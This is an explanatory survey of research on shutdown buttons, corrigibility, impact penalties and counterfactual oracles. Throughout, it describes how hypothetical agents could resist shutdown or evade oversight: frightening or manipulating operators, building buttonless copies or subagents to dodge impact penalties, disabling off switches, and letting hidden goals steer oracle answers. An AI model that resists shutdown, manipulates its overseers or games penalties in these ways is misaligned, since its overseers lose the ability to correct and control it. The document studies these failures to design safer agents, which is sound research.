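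Wentworth replied that this calculation uses conditioning. Under intervention, the probability of the lottery win stays at 1/3 whatever the subagents agree to do. The first subagent expects 2 and the second expects −2 either way, so neither gains anything by conspiring.

The default action is harder to choose. If it is the obvious one, doing nothing, a subagent that wants a shutdown may like it so much that it vetoes everything else. Wentworth and Lorell say that u₂ must somehow allow for outcomes better than doing nothing. They leave open how to write such a function and how much bargaining power each subagent should have.

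### Supposing that somebody wants to press

Another proposal intervenes earlier in the causal chain, on whether people try to press the button. Its goal is U = B_s + V_f, where the subscript s means "if a human tries to press" and f means "if no human tries". B is 1 if the button goes down and the AI shuts down within, say, a minute, and V is the AI's original goal. The button and its wiring are downstream of the attempt, so an AI that locks the door or cuts the wires loses B_s. This gives it a reason to keep the button within reach.

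Nate Soares, the lead author of the 2015 paper, asked the proposal's author what such an AI would believe. If it thinks it lives in either an s world or an f world, it has a reason to find out which. It could wake up, frighten people and watch whether they reach for the button. The author answered that in training, people's wish to press the button must never depend on the AI's behavior, and that in an s world the wish can come and go at any time. Soares showed that a version with several random changes of mind still gave the AI a reason to frighten people, since their reaction would reveal the latest change sooner.

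Soares then described a repaired version, in which the AI believes that chance fixes in advance how much people will want a shutdown at every moment. Such an AI watches people closely but sees no use in deceiving them about its purposes. Soares could not quickly find a flaw in this version and called the observation worthwhile.

One remaining objection was that people's wishes do respond to what an AI does in the real world, and a capable system would notice that its training was misleading. The author replied that a neural network could learn an exception for this one kind of human behavior if every training episode contradicted the general rule, but admitted underestimating the problem. Soares also pointed out that the AI could build a copy of itself with no button, then press its own button and let the copy pursue V. The author agreed and said that preventing this would require a separate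 measure of the AI's impact on the world.

The reply about a learned exception is not very reassuring, because it relies on the system failing to draw a conclusion that all its other evidence supports. A more capable system is less likely to fail in this way.

### Betting on the supposition

An agent that plans under do(no press) has the same fault as the 2015 agent. It will bet at any odds that nobody presses the button, because its calculation assumes the button is never pressed.

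Taylor pointed out a stranger problem with intervention, which is that the agent acts as though the button's state doesn't depend on whether anyone pushes it. Suppose somebody pushes the button on 10% of days, and it sticks and stays up on 1 push in 1,000. A ticket that pays £1 if somebody pushes the button and it stays up is worth a hundredth of a penny. An agent planning under do(no press) sees a 10% chance of winning and would pay up to 10 pence, so anyone with ordinary beliefs can keep selling it such tickets at an expected profit.

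The agent also ignores useful warnings. Suppose it sees a coin toss and then makes either a paperclip or a staple, and people press the button exactly when the coin lands heads. A paperclip scores 3 if they press and a staple scores 2 if they don't. Making a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails would score 2.5 on average. An agent that ignores the channel treats the button as a separate coin toss, so it expects that policy to score only 1.25 and always making paperclips to score 1.5, and it makes paperclips every time. One could defend this, since the coin matters only through the button and the designers told the agent to ignore that. But the designers would surely want an agent that sees its operators running towards the button to start limiting the damage.

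Taylor argues that the agent makes bad bets because it neglects nearly all the situations it will actually face, and would prefer a method without causal counterfactuals, if one exists. Wentworth thinks some inefficiency may be acceptable if it yields an agent that people can correct. As a first fix, Wentworth would add a subagent that uses the unedited model to bet inside the system, which would correct the system's odds. It is unclear whether this would bring back the incentive to control the button. Wentworth also expects the proposal to fail in Newcomb-style problems, as causal decision theory does, and would respond by also intervening on every simulated copy of the button.

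### Who looks after the button?

If the supposition sets the button directly, it also makes the operators unnecessary for pressing it. The agent has a reason to maintain whatever connects the button to the shutdown, because the term with do(press) depends on it, but no reason to maintain whatever connects the operators to the button. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their agent would not particularly care if its actions killed the operators as a side effect.

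Carey and Everitt set out what designers would need in addition. They prove that an agent benefits its user, or at least does no harm on average, if it meets three conditions:

- It is obedient, meaning that it shuts down whenever the human asks.
- It ensures that the human is vigilant, meaning that the human asks for a shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse in expectation.
- It is cautious, meaning that shutting it down would not leave the human with a negative expected utility.

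Without caution, an agent could avoid a shutdown by making itself indispensable. Causal indifference can make an agent obedient if an obedient policy exists. But the proof depends on the assumption that indifference makes the agent vigilant and cautious, and indifference does nothing to make the agent keep people properly informed.

Carey and Everitt give an example in which that assumption fails. A human is equally likely to want a shutdown or not, and the agent's task goes slightly better if it manipulates the human. A manipulated human sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown they want, which lowers their utility by 4. The agent manipulates the human anyway, because both terms in its objective suppose the instruction and neither reflects that the instruction has become less accurate. The agent then obeys whatever instruction it gets. The human's average utility is −1/4, worse than if the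 agent had shut down.

Carey and Everitt propose making the three conditions explicit constraints on the agent. This works in theory, but checking for vigilance requires the human's true utility function, and designers who knew it would have much less need for a button. They suggest approximations, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans. The goal B_s + V_f gives the AI a reason to look after the button, but it supposes the wish to press, so the AI has no reason to make sure the wish is well informed.

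Supposing that the button stays up can also lead the agent to see people as enemies. In Taylor's second problem, operators who push the button and see nothing happen will try something else, such as bombs. The agent gives great weight to situations in which the button fails, so it prepares for the bombs, perhaps by manipulating the operators in advance. The operators could promise not to use bombs if the button fails, but Taylor calls that brittle and unrealistic.

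Holtman found a similar effect in simulations, where people in the planning world attacked the agent because their terminal didn't work. One remedy is to edit the planning world again, giving its people powerful weapons so that the agent doesn't expect to win a fight. Holtman warns that this could make the agent with the input terminal more dangerous in reality.

### Where to make the cut

Every intervention acts on a variable that somebody has chosen. Holtman's agent is indifferent to the signal from its input terminal, but that doesn't stop it from taking the terminal apart to make paperclips from the metal. Holtman's solution is to put the terminal far from the factory and supply scrap metal closer by, so that the scrap is always easier to use. This works as long as the agent's model correctly estimates the effort of getting metal from each source.

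Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman examined the choice of variable with an example from mobile games. A system that picks opponents for new players is designed to get them to spend money. A plain sword and a flashy one work equally well, but the flashy one costs more. If the system matches a player with a strong opponent who carries the flashy sword, the player loses, concludes that the sword won the fight, and buys one. To remove the incentive to mislead players, a designer could score the system on what the player would have bought with their original ranking of the items, leaving everything else as it was after the match.

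Suppose the plain sword costs £5 and the flashy one £20. If the player's mistake is part of the ranking, the cut removes it. The player then learns from either opponent that swords are useful, the predicted sale is £5, and the system has no incentive to mislead anyone. If the designer's model instead counts the mistake as "knowledge of the game", the cut leaves it in place and the predicted sale is £20 again. Holtman replied that a designer can keep splitting off more variables and cutting them too. Each cut weakens the system's ability to raise sales by any means, and Holtman notes that picking opponents at random would be a simpler way to weaken it.

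The direction of an arrow can matter just as much. Suppose a factory has a fault and a button press on the same 20% of days, and neither on the others. These records fit a model in which faults cause people to press the button, and also one in which the sudden stop from a press causes the fault. U_N is 10 for a day without a fault and 0 for a day with one, minus 1 if the agent makes a repair that prevents all faults. If faults cause presses, do(no press) leaves the faults in place, so a day without the repair is worth 8 on average, and the agent makes the repair to get 9. If presses cause faults, do(no press) removes the faults, so a day without the repair is worth 10, and the agent doesn't make it.

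An agent can also change the real causal arrows. Intervening on the button changes only what lies downstream of it, so the agent gains by making its costs depend on the button being pressed. Suppose the factory has to dispose of toxic waste, which costs 1 unit. The agent could instead store the waste in a tank that empties into the river whenever somebody presses the button. Under do(no press), the tank never empties and the agent saves 1 unit. But if the operators press the button every evening to end the agent's shift, the waste goes into the river each time.

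The term with do(press) can prevent this only if U_S counts the poisoned river as well as the shutdown. Carey and Everitt's condition of caution would rule out a tank harmful enough to lower the human's expected utility after a shutdown below zero. In both cases the designers have to specify which harms count, and a goal that rewards only switching off doesn't include those harms.

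## Comparing with what a default policy would have produced

Under do(no press), the factory agent could benefit from its waste tank because its own actions still affected what happened in the world where the button wasn't pressed. A designer can avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what would have happened if the agent had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, instead of what would have happened if the button hadn't been pressed. Nothing the agent does now can change what would have happened under the default policy.

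Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope that holds a reward function. The designers could tell a new agent to maximize:

- the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago;
- the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour's time;
- the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour's time if nobody had turned the agent on.

The agent can't influence what somebody wrote an hour ago. If its goal is whatever the envelope will hold in an hour, it can write in an easy goal. Under the counterfactual version it can still do that, but its own message is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have held. People can spend the hour thinking, and what they write is good evidence of what they would have written anyway as long as the agent leaves them alone, which gives it a reason to do so.

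### A recipe for any learning process

The same construction makes any process for learning a goal uninfluenceable, so that only facts about the environment determine the goal. Let μ be a possible environment, h a complete history of actions and observations, and P(R | h, ρ) the probability that the learning process ρ settles on reward function R after h. The designers choose a default policy π and define:

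P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ), summed over all histories h

For each environment, the agent works out which histories the default policy would produce there, and averages what the learning process would conclude from them. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so after its actual history h′ it weights the answers by how likely each environment now looks:

P(R | h′) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h′), summed over all environments μ

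The agent's real actions affect the result only through P(μ | h′), as evidence about μ. In the example of the child who adopts whichever career a parent recommends, suppose the default policy is to ask the mother. The right career is then whatever the mother would say. The child can still ask the father, but his answer matters only as evidence of what she would say.

The chess-playing agent, which swapped its goal before the coin toss and then lost on purpose, shows why designers need this and can't settle for an unriggable process. Suppose the agent wins half its games when it tries and can lose 99% of them on purpose. Playing honestly is worth 0.5, and swapping and then losing is worth 0.99. If the default policy is not to swap, the goal is a win for the agent's own color whatever it did before the toss, and losing on purpose is worth 0.01. (This assumes a model in which the coin would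 have landed the same way under the default, and equally good models can disagree about that.)

The child's question can have the same defect. If all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the child has even odds of hearing "banker" or "doctor" from either parent, so the process is unriggable. But in the case where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the child's career depends on which parent the child asks, so no fact about the environment determines the goal.

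Being uninfluenceable doesn't guarantee a sensible goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same optimal behavior, if the set of possible environments is large enough. In the child example, if both parents would say banker, the counterpart's goal is 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward, which nobody would take the advice to mean. The default policy helps because it ties the goal to facts people care about, here what a parent would have said.

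### The career question in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a four-by-three grid. Money lies one square north of the agent and a stethoscope one square south. The father stands one square west of the agent and the mother two squares east. The money is worth 10 if the right career is banking, and the stethoscope is worth 1 if it is medicine. Otherwise, each is worth nothing. The agent loses 0.1 every turn.

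The ordinary agent gives each career a weight of one half until it meets one of the parents, then adopts the career that parent names. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk east to the mother, so the right career is the one she would name. The table gives the scores of the best policies, which both agents found by trial and error.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Score it expects | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
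|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father, obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent knows what the mother will say but has to hear her say it before banking becomes its goal. It spends five turns on a trip that the counterfactual agent makes in one. The extra turns reduce its reward by 0.4 whichever career is right. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse on every goal it might learn, so it would not waste these turns.

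When both parents would say doctor, the ordinary agent avoids asking. Not asking keeps its goal half banker, so it values the money at 5 and expects 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. But the right career is medicine, so the money is worth nothing.

With all four combinations equally likely, the father is attractive because he is closer. Asking him and acting on his answer takes three turns, compared with five for the mother. But the parents disagree half the time, and then the agent fetches the wrong object and scores −0.3, so its true average is (5.2 − 0.3)/2 = 2.45.

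However, the "true" scores depend on the default policy. If the default had been to walk west, the father's word would have been correct and the ordinary agent's 5.2 would have been its true score. The experiment shows that an agent can stick to a default once it has one, but it doesn't show which default to choose.

### People can't correct the goal later

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to settle a great deal in advance and define terms like "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine.

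For example, suppose the agent floods a basement and its horrified owners write "never use the hose" in the envelope. If nobody had turned the agent on, there would have been no flood and no such message. The agent can fully understand the message and still conclude that it isn't part of its goal.

"Not turned on" is also an awkward default because people seldom write instructions for a machine they have left off. In the counterfactual, the envelope might be empty or contain a note about getting the machine repaired. A default in which the agent runs but stays silent for an hour would avoid this particular problem. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" and easier to modify at run time.

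### Penalties for side effects

Designers can also use a default policy more modestly, by leaving the task reward as it is and penalizing changes that the task didn't require. A robot told to carry a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, and nobody wants to list everything else it shouldn't break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

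r − β × d(s; s′)

where r is the task reward, s is the actual state of the world, s′ is a baseline state, d measures the distance between them, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They compare three baselines:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

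An example with one conveyor belt is enough to tell them apart. The belt carries a vase, which will fall off the end and break, and a plate of sushi, which a customer at the end will eat. A robot earns a reward of 10 for taking the vase off the belt, and should then leave both items alone.

Under the first two baselines, the robot loses 1 for each item whose condition (whole or not) differs from the baseline, in each of the five steps after the belt finishes. Under the stepwise baseline, it loses 1 whenever an action changes what eventually happens to an item, compared with doing nothing at that moment.

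| Plan | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the vase, leave the sushi | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Save the vase, take the sushi from the customer | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Save the vase, collect the 10, put the vase back | 0 | 10 | 8 |

With the starting state as the baseline, an eaten meal counts as damage, so the robot takes the customer's sushi. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. With the inaction baseline, the robot leaves the sushi alone, but an intact vase counts as a deviation because it would have broken if the robot had done nothing. So the robot rescues the vase, collects its reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, which they call offsetting. Only the stepwise baseline makes the intended plan score highest, because it penalizes the rescue once, when it happens, and would penalize the robot again for undoing it.

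Experiments on separate sushi and vase gridworlds showed the same pattern. Penalties sensitive to the size of an effect led to interference when the baseline was the starting state, and most of them led to offsetting when the baseline was inaction. Neither happened with the stepwise baseline.

### Measuring the distance

The choice of d also matters. A simple version measures how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. But breaking one vase already makes that impossible, so a robot that has broken one gets no extra penalty for breaking a hundred.

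Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead. The penalty is how much harder it is to reach a state from s than from s′, averaged over every possible state of the world, counting states that have become easier to reach as zero. Suppose a room holds ten fragile objects and nothing else matters. Breaking one makes half of the possible states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75.

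This is an improvement, but the penalty for breaking something shrinks as the robot breaks more things. A robot that has to break three eggs for an omelette gets a penalty of 0.875 for the eggs, after which breaking a vase adds only 0.0625, instead of the 0.5 it would add if nothing else were broken. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, which would help but would require specifying what people value.

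Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best score the agent could get on that goal after taking action a in state s. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is:

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, summed over the auxiliary goals

The hope is that an action that barely changes the agent's ability to pursue many different goals will also preserve its ability to pursue the right one, which the designers may not have written down. These auxiliary goals can even be random. In one gridworld, five were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner.

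The penalty uses an absolute value so that it applies when the agent becomes more capable as well as when it becomes less capable. If doing nothing would lead to a shutdown, an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal than it would have been, and a penalty that counts only losses would not apply. Relative reachability failed in this way in Turner and colleagues' tests.

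Attainable utility preservation can give the same action too small a penalty if it looks only one step ahead. Suppose the agent has two steps to disable the switch, and its single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, discounted by 0.4% per step. Disabling the switch now is worth 250, and doing nothing now but disabling it on the next step is worth 249. The penalty is therefore 1, although the real alternative is a shutdown worth 0. Using a model of the environment to forecast several steps of doing nothing after each option brings the penalty close to its proper size. With such forecasts and the stepwise baseline, the agent passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests. When the starting state was used as the baseline instead, the agent interfered, and with the inaction baseline it put a rescued vase back on the belt.

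Neither measure distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a chemical plant where the agent is penalized for the mass of waste released. If one reaction releases five tonnes of oxygen and another releases one tonne of poison, the agent chooses the second because it releases less mass.

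### A door left open

The stepwise baseline has its own weakness, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The agent receives a penalty when it opens the door, because the forecast includes the broken vase. But once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door behind it. Under the scoring in the conveyor-belt example, closing the door would even add another penalty of 1, because it changes the vase's fate a second time.

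The inaction baseline handles the door correctly, since the vase would be whole if the agent had stayed at home. The agent should undo its own effects in the door case but not in the rescued vase case, and neither baseline distinguishes the two.

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues chose the inaction baseline and gave it a stronger justification. Their agent earns an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable, but only those that would also have been achievable under the default policy. It gets no credit for saving the sushi, because the customer eats it under the default policy. They say an interference incentive exists if, when there is no task to perform, some policy earns more of this extra reward than the default policy does. They prove that no such policy exists in deterministic environments.

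That leaves offsetting, which they would prevent by paying for the result instead of the act. If the robot earns 2 for every step in which the vase is safe and loses 1 for the deviation, it does better by keeping the vase. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of the states it is paid for.
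- Many tasks have no finished state to pay for.
- An agent that keeps earning after the job is done has a new reason to resist being shut down.

One paper concludes that the field needs a new baseline and sketches one that uses a causal graph. The agent may not undo the effects of achieving its goal, such as the vase's survival, but may undo any other effect, such as the open door. This is sensible, but it brings back the question of who decides which causal links the graph contains.

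### Acting through a subagent

With the stepwise baseline, an agent that does nothing receives no penalty, because its action is the same as the baseline action. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong points out that the agent can therefore build a subagent and then do nothing forever while the subagent acts without restriction.

The agent can be penalized only for building the subagent, and it can avoid most of that penalty too. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, the agent programs its subagent to do nothing for two turns and then act freely. During those two turns the agent could still pursue its auxiliary goal as well as before, so a penalty calculated one step ahead is zero.

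Krakovna objected that nobody should use the stepwise baseline without forecasts. A forecast in which the agent does nothing would include the subagent's later actions, and designers could pick auxiliary goals that almost any subagent would affect. Armstrong replied that the penalty for building the subagent also has to exceed the penalty for doing the job safely. The agent is penalized once for the construction and not afterwards, so building the subagent may still be the way to get anything done with the smallest penalty.

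Forecasts of this kind in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the subagent does, and attainable utility preservation also has trouble with that baseline. Armstrong's example is a grid with a blue button, which is the agent's goal, and a red button, which defines the penalty. The agent starts eight steps from the red button and is penalized whenever it could reach that button in fewer than eight. The direct route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the agent has to take a detour of 28 turns to avoid the penalty. A subagent can take the direct route in 9 turns while the agent stays where it started and incurs no penalty. Building the subagent is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns.

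The trick requires the agent to give up some control. If the agent could shout "go south!" and the subagent would obey, the agent could get the red button pressed quickly, and the penalty would reflect that. An obvious fix is to count the subagent's abilities as well, but then the designers have to define a subagent. Armstrong gives the hard case of a boulder that the agent sets rolling towards the blue button, where it makes little sense to ask how soon the boulder could reach the red button if it wanted to.

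The agent doesn't need a subagent to do this. If it can lock its steering so that it can only walk straight ahead, it can take the short route itself, because it could no longer turn aside to the red button. The penalty depends on what the agent could do, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own abilities. In a more extreme case, Armstrong imagines a subagent that carries the agent around in a box and promises to obey it in circumstances that will never arise. The promise keeps the agent's measured abilities at the required level, while the subagent gathers as much power as it likes.

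Some penalties can't be evaded with a subagent under the inaction baseline. One compares the expected values of a vast number of facts about the world, regardless of what the agent could do. Another counts only the agent's losses of ability, but that kind of penalty let the agent disable its off switch. Penalizing gains as well protects the switch but gives the agent a reason to have somebody else hold its power.

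### What counts as doing nothing

This comparison assumes an agreed definition of inaction. An earlier proposal defined it as the agent never being turned on, while Krakovna and colleagues use a policy of always choosing a "do nothing" action. Restaurant staff who see a motionless robot beside the belt may assume that it will catch the vase, whereas staff without a robot would catch the vase themselves. If the staff leave it to the robot and the vase breaks, an intact vase is a deviation from the "do nothing" baseline but not from the baseline in which the robot was never turned on.

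In some jobs, doing nothing is disastrous. If the agent is driving on a winding road, the stepwise baseline is a crash, and Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent then receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. If the penalty counts only losses, an agent could exploit this by choosing the winding road, where it would receive no penalty for anything short of a crash.

A very accurate model of the world causes the opposite problem. Where small disturbances grow, as in the weather, every action leads to a world that differs from the baseline in countless details, so the agent is heavily penalized for doing anything. Lowering the penalty's weight until the agent starts to work may take it directly from doing nothing to acting recklessly, because the range of useful weights can be very narrow. Lindner and colleagues favor comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over outside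 disturbances, instead of comparing two specific sequences of events. A storm that was equally likely whether or not the agent acted would then add nothing to the penalty. They knew of no working version in 2021.

More recent work has not settled on one baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) compares the three standard baselines and chooses stepwise inaction for the usual reasons. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation but replaces the fixed penalty weight with one that adjusts while the agent runs. This gives a formal guarantee on how often violations occur, though presumably not against an agent that keeps its effects out of the scores that define a violation. For agents built on language models, *Small agents should know what their tools do*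 (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied side effects at evaluation time, for instance by having a second language model imitate the agent's tools. Such tests can expose a harmful habit, but they add nothing to the agent's goal to discourage it.

Another possible default is to let a person decide. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy for agents that can hand any decision to a human, which uses the expected performance of an agent that always does so as the reference point. Kosoy's proposal measures performance rather than side effects, but the same default would suit a side-effect penalty for a car, since a human driver follows the bends in the road. The agent can't lower the standard if the comparison begins at the start of the journey. But if the comparison restarts at every step, the agent can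 first get the car into a skid, and then it only has to do as well as a person who takes the wheel mid-skid.

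## Making the supposed event happen at random

The results of a default policy exist only in the agent's model, so nobody can check them against experience. Designers can instead make the supposed event actually happen on a small share of occasions and score the agent only on those. A chance mechanism that the agent can't affect picks the occasions.

Suppose the event X happens with probability p, and the agent gets a fixed score c whenever it doesn't. The expected score of an action a is then:

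(1 − p) × c + p × E[U | X; a]

The agent can't change p or c, so it picks the action with the highest E[U | X; a]. It therefore behaves as if X were certain, however small p is. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove this for unriggable events and call it effective disbelief, because the agent acts as though the ordinary case could never happen.

This still uses conditioning, which gave an earlier agent a reason to build an arm that pressed its off button when a coin landed tails. Making the event random removes that reason because conditioning and intervention then give the same result. If X depends only on its own independent background input, an intervention on X has no incoming causal links to cut, and learning that X happened gives no information about the rest of the world except through X's effects. So E[U | X; a] = E[U | do(X); a].

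In the park example, predicted ice cream sales for a crowd of 3 were 4.5 under conditioning and 3 under intervention. Suppose the park picks days by lottery and buses in enough people on those days to make the crowd exactly 3. The lottery days are no warmer than others on average, so expected sales are 3 under either definition. Medical researchers assign treatments at random for the same reason.

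The chance mechanism needs a fixed probability, and it also has to be independent of everything else that affects the score. Otherwise, the arm could make every press coincide with tails without changing how often presses happened.

### A button that fails once in a billion presses

Suppose the off button contains a device that blocks the shutdown once in a billion presses, and the agent chooses its actions supposing that the device will block it. The agent then expects to keep working after any press, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing one. In reality, nearly every press shuts the agent down. Building the arm is therefore worth no more than watching the coin, as it was under intervention.

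Armstrong used such a device to answer Taylor's example of the sleeping agent, whose subagent pressed the button after low draws. He based the compensation on the average draw when somebody pressed and the switch failed, instead of the average when nobody pressed. This brings the strategy's score back to 5.5, the same as never pressing. The switch may never fail in practice, but the possibility that it could gives the agent's model a definite set of cases to average over.

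In the supposed world, people still press a button and nothing happens, so Taylor's worry that the agent would prepare for operators with bombs applies here too.

### The concert robot and the 1% of customers

The robot at the concert door gives everybody a wristband because each one is worth a point later at the bar. Armstrong and O'Rourke fix this using the human staff, who already check a random 1% of customers. For each drink served, the robot now gains 1 point if staff checked the customer and found an adult, and loses 1 point if they checked and found a minor. Drinks for unchecked customers don't affect its score. The robot still loses a point at the door for each mistake that staff correct.

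When staff do check a customer, the robot earns 1 at the bar if it gave a wristband to an adult. If it gave one to a minor, staff remove the wristband, and the robot loses 1 and sells no drink. Looks are right two times out of three, so a wristband is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 for a customer who looks adult and 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 for one who looks underage. Refusing is worth 0 either way. If the robot wrongly refuses an adult, it loses 1 at the door, but staff give the adult a wristband and the robot earns the point back at the bar. The robot therefore sorts people honestly by looks, including the 99% whom nobody checks.

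People also keep some control over the robot, which they largely lost with a default policy. A minor whom staff had checked would have no wristband, so when the robot sees a wristband on someone at the bar, it can only gain by serving the drink. If staff take the wristband away, the robot refuses to serve that person.

The scheme depends on the robot never being able to rule out a check, which Armstrong and O'Rourke make a formal condition. If the robot learned that the inspector had gone home, it would have no reason to refuse a drink to a child. A more capable robot that could predict the inspector's choices would sort carefully only the 1% that would be checked. Designers can make this prediction harder by choosing at random what to check only after the robot has acted.

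### An oracle that earns points only for unread answers

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Its answers still affect the world, and a capable oracle might word one so that its readers give it more power. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume, as a worst case, that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle, which would then collect the highest possible reward. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answers would remove its incentive to give that answer, but also any incentive to give a useful one.

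Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

1. The oracle gives an answer o to a question about some quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. With a small probability, an erasure E happens, and nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and scores the answer, for example with −(F − o)².
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

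The squared error is smallest on average when o = E[F | E], the expected value of F given an erasure. Since nobody reads the answer after an erasure, the answer can't influence F in the cases that count toward the error. The oracle therefore can't reduce its error by persuading people to release it.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws this as two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first.

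Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. After an erasure, each company earned a fixed base profit. If people read the forecast, the company earned 70% of that base profit plus 60% of the forecast. If the oracle forecasts 6 for a company with a base profit of 6 and people read the forecast, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would come true, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, and an oracle scored on published forecasts could learn to make that forecast. The counterfactual oracle learned to forecast 6. Its error fell to zero after erasures but not when people read its forecasts.

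So the design avoids self-fulfilling prophecies by giving forecasts that are wrong whenever publishing them changes the outcome. People want this for some questions. Holtman points out that someone who asks about future dangers wants the prediction to lead people to prevent them. A forecast of the accidents that would happen without a warning is more useful for this than one that already accounts for the warning's effect.

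The questions must also have answers that an automatic system can score. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, an oracle has a reason to answer accurately only if, after an erasure, doctors try the treatment and the system records the result.

### Asking the oracle to assume it has no influence

Erasing real answers is wasteful, and an AI that understands hypothetical questions might not need to do so. Yoshua Bengio's research group took this approach in February 2025 with the Scientist AI, a design for a system that estimates probabilities from a model of the world and has no goals. A question can assume that the system's output has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. The system also keeps no memory between questions.

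The group warned about premises that contradict the training data. If the data imply that a premise is impossible, the conditional probability is 0/0. Every answer then satisfies the training objective equally well, so if the system had acquired a hidden goal, that goal could determine the answer. The group proposed refusing questions with nearly impossible premises and having a second copy of the system judge whether releasing an answer would do harm. Actually erasing some answers avoids the problem, because the premise "nobody read the answer" then has a known probability above zero and examples in the data.

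Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, makes a simpler objection. Anyone who reads the answer knows that it was not deleted, but the answer describes a world in which it was. For example, an investor who reads a forecast of 6 will see a profit of 7.8.

Later versions of the Scientist AI moved away from the assumption of no influence. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) ask how likely an event would be if the system answered q, for many values of q, but say that getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) treat the published answer as an intervention, so supposing a different answer changes predictions about the future but not beliefs about the past. Training could include toy cases in which a prediction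 affects its own outcome, but the real effects of the system's answers never feed back into the training run that produced it.

This describes the right world, but several answers may each come true if announced. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that number correct. An oracle that picks one is therefore choosing her startup's chance of success, and a hidden goal could influence the choice.

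Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to a separate program that follows written rules open to audit, such as preferring the safer answer. If no answer would come true exactly, the program can pick one that comes close. Heitzig would remove the choice altogether by having the oracle report a set of values. It is the smallest set with two properties:

- However readers narrow the set down, the resulting probability is still in the set.
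- Every value in the set is the result of some such narrowing.

Giving no answer counts as one way of narrowing, so the set always includes what would happen without a forecast. If the set must be an interval and people react smoothly enough, it runs from that value to the prophecy that readers would reach by asking repeatedly. For the company above, it would run from 6 to 10.5.

This rule leaves the oracle nothing to choose, but the result depends heavily on the starting point. In Heitzig's worked example, the startup has a 0.4 chance of success if the oracle says nothing. That is below the tipping point at 0.8, so the set includes 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9. A variant of the rule produces a set that includes all three values, but a range from 0.1 to 0.9 gives the founder very little information.

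### Staking everything on the rare case

An agent that acts as if X were certain will bet on X at any odds, just as the 2015 agent bet that its button would not be pressed. The agent with the unreliable button could also reuse the tank that released toxic waste into the river, this time by wiring it to the shutdown itself, which never happens in the supposed case.

Designers can reduce this risk by choosing an event that barely affects which plans are good, and by giving the agent few ways to bet. The concert robot meets the first condition, since the customers whom staff check are otherwise like the rest. The oracle meets the second, because it can bet only through its answer.

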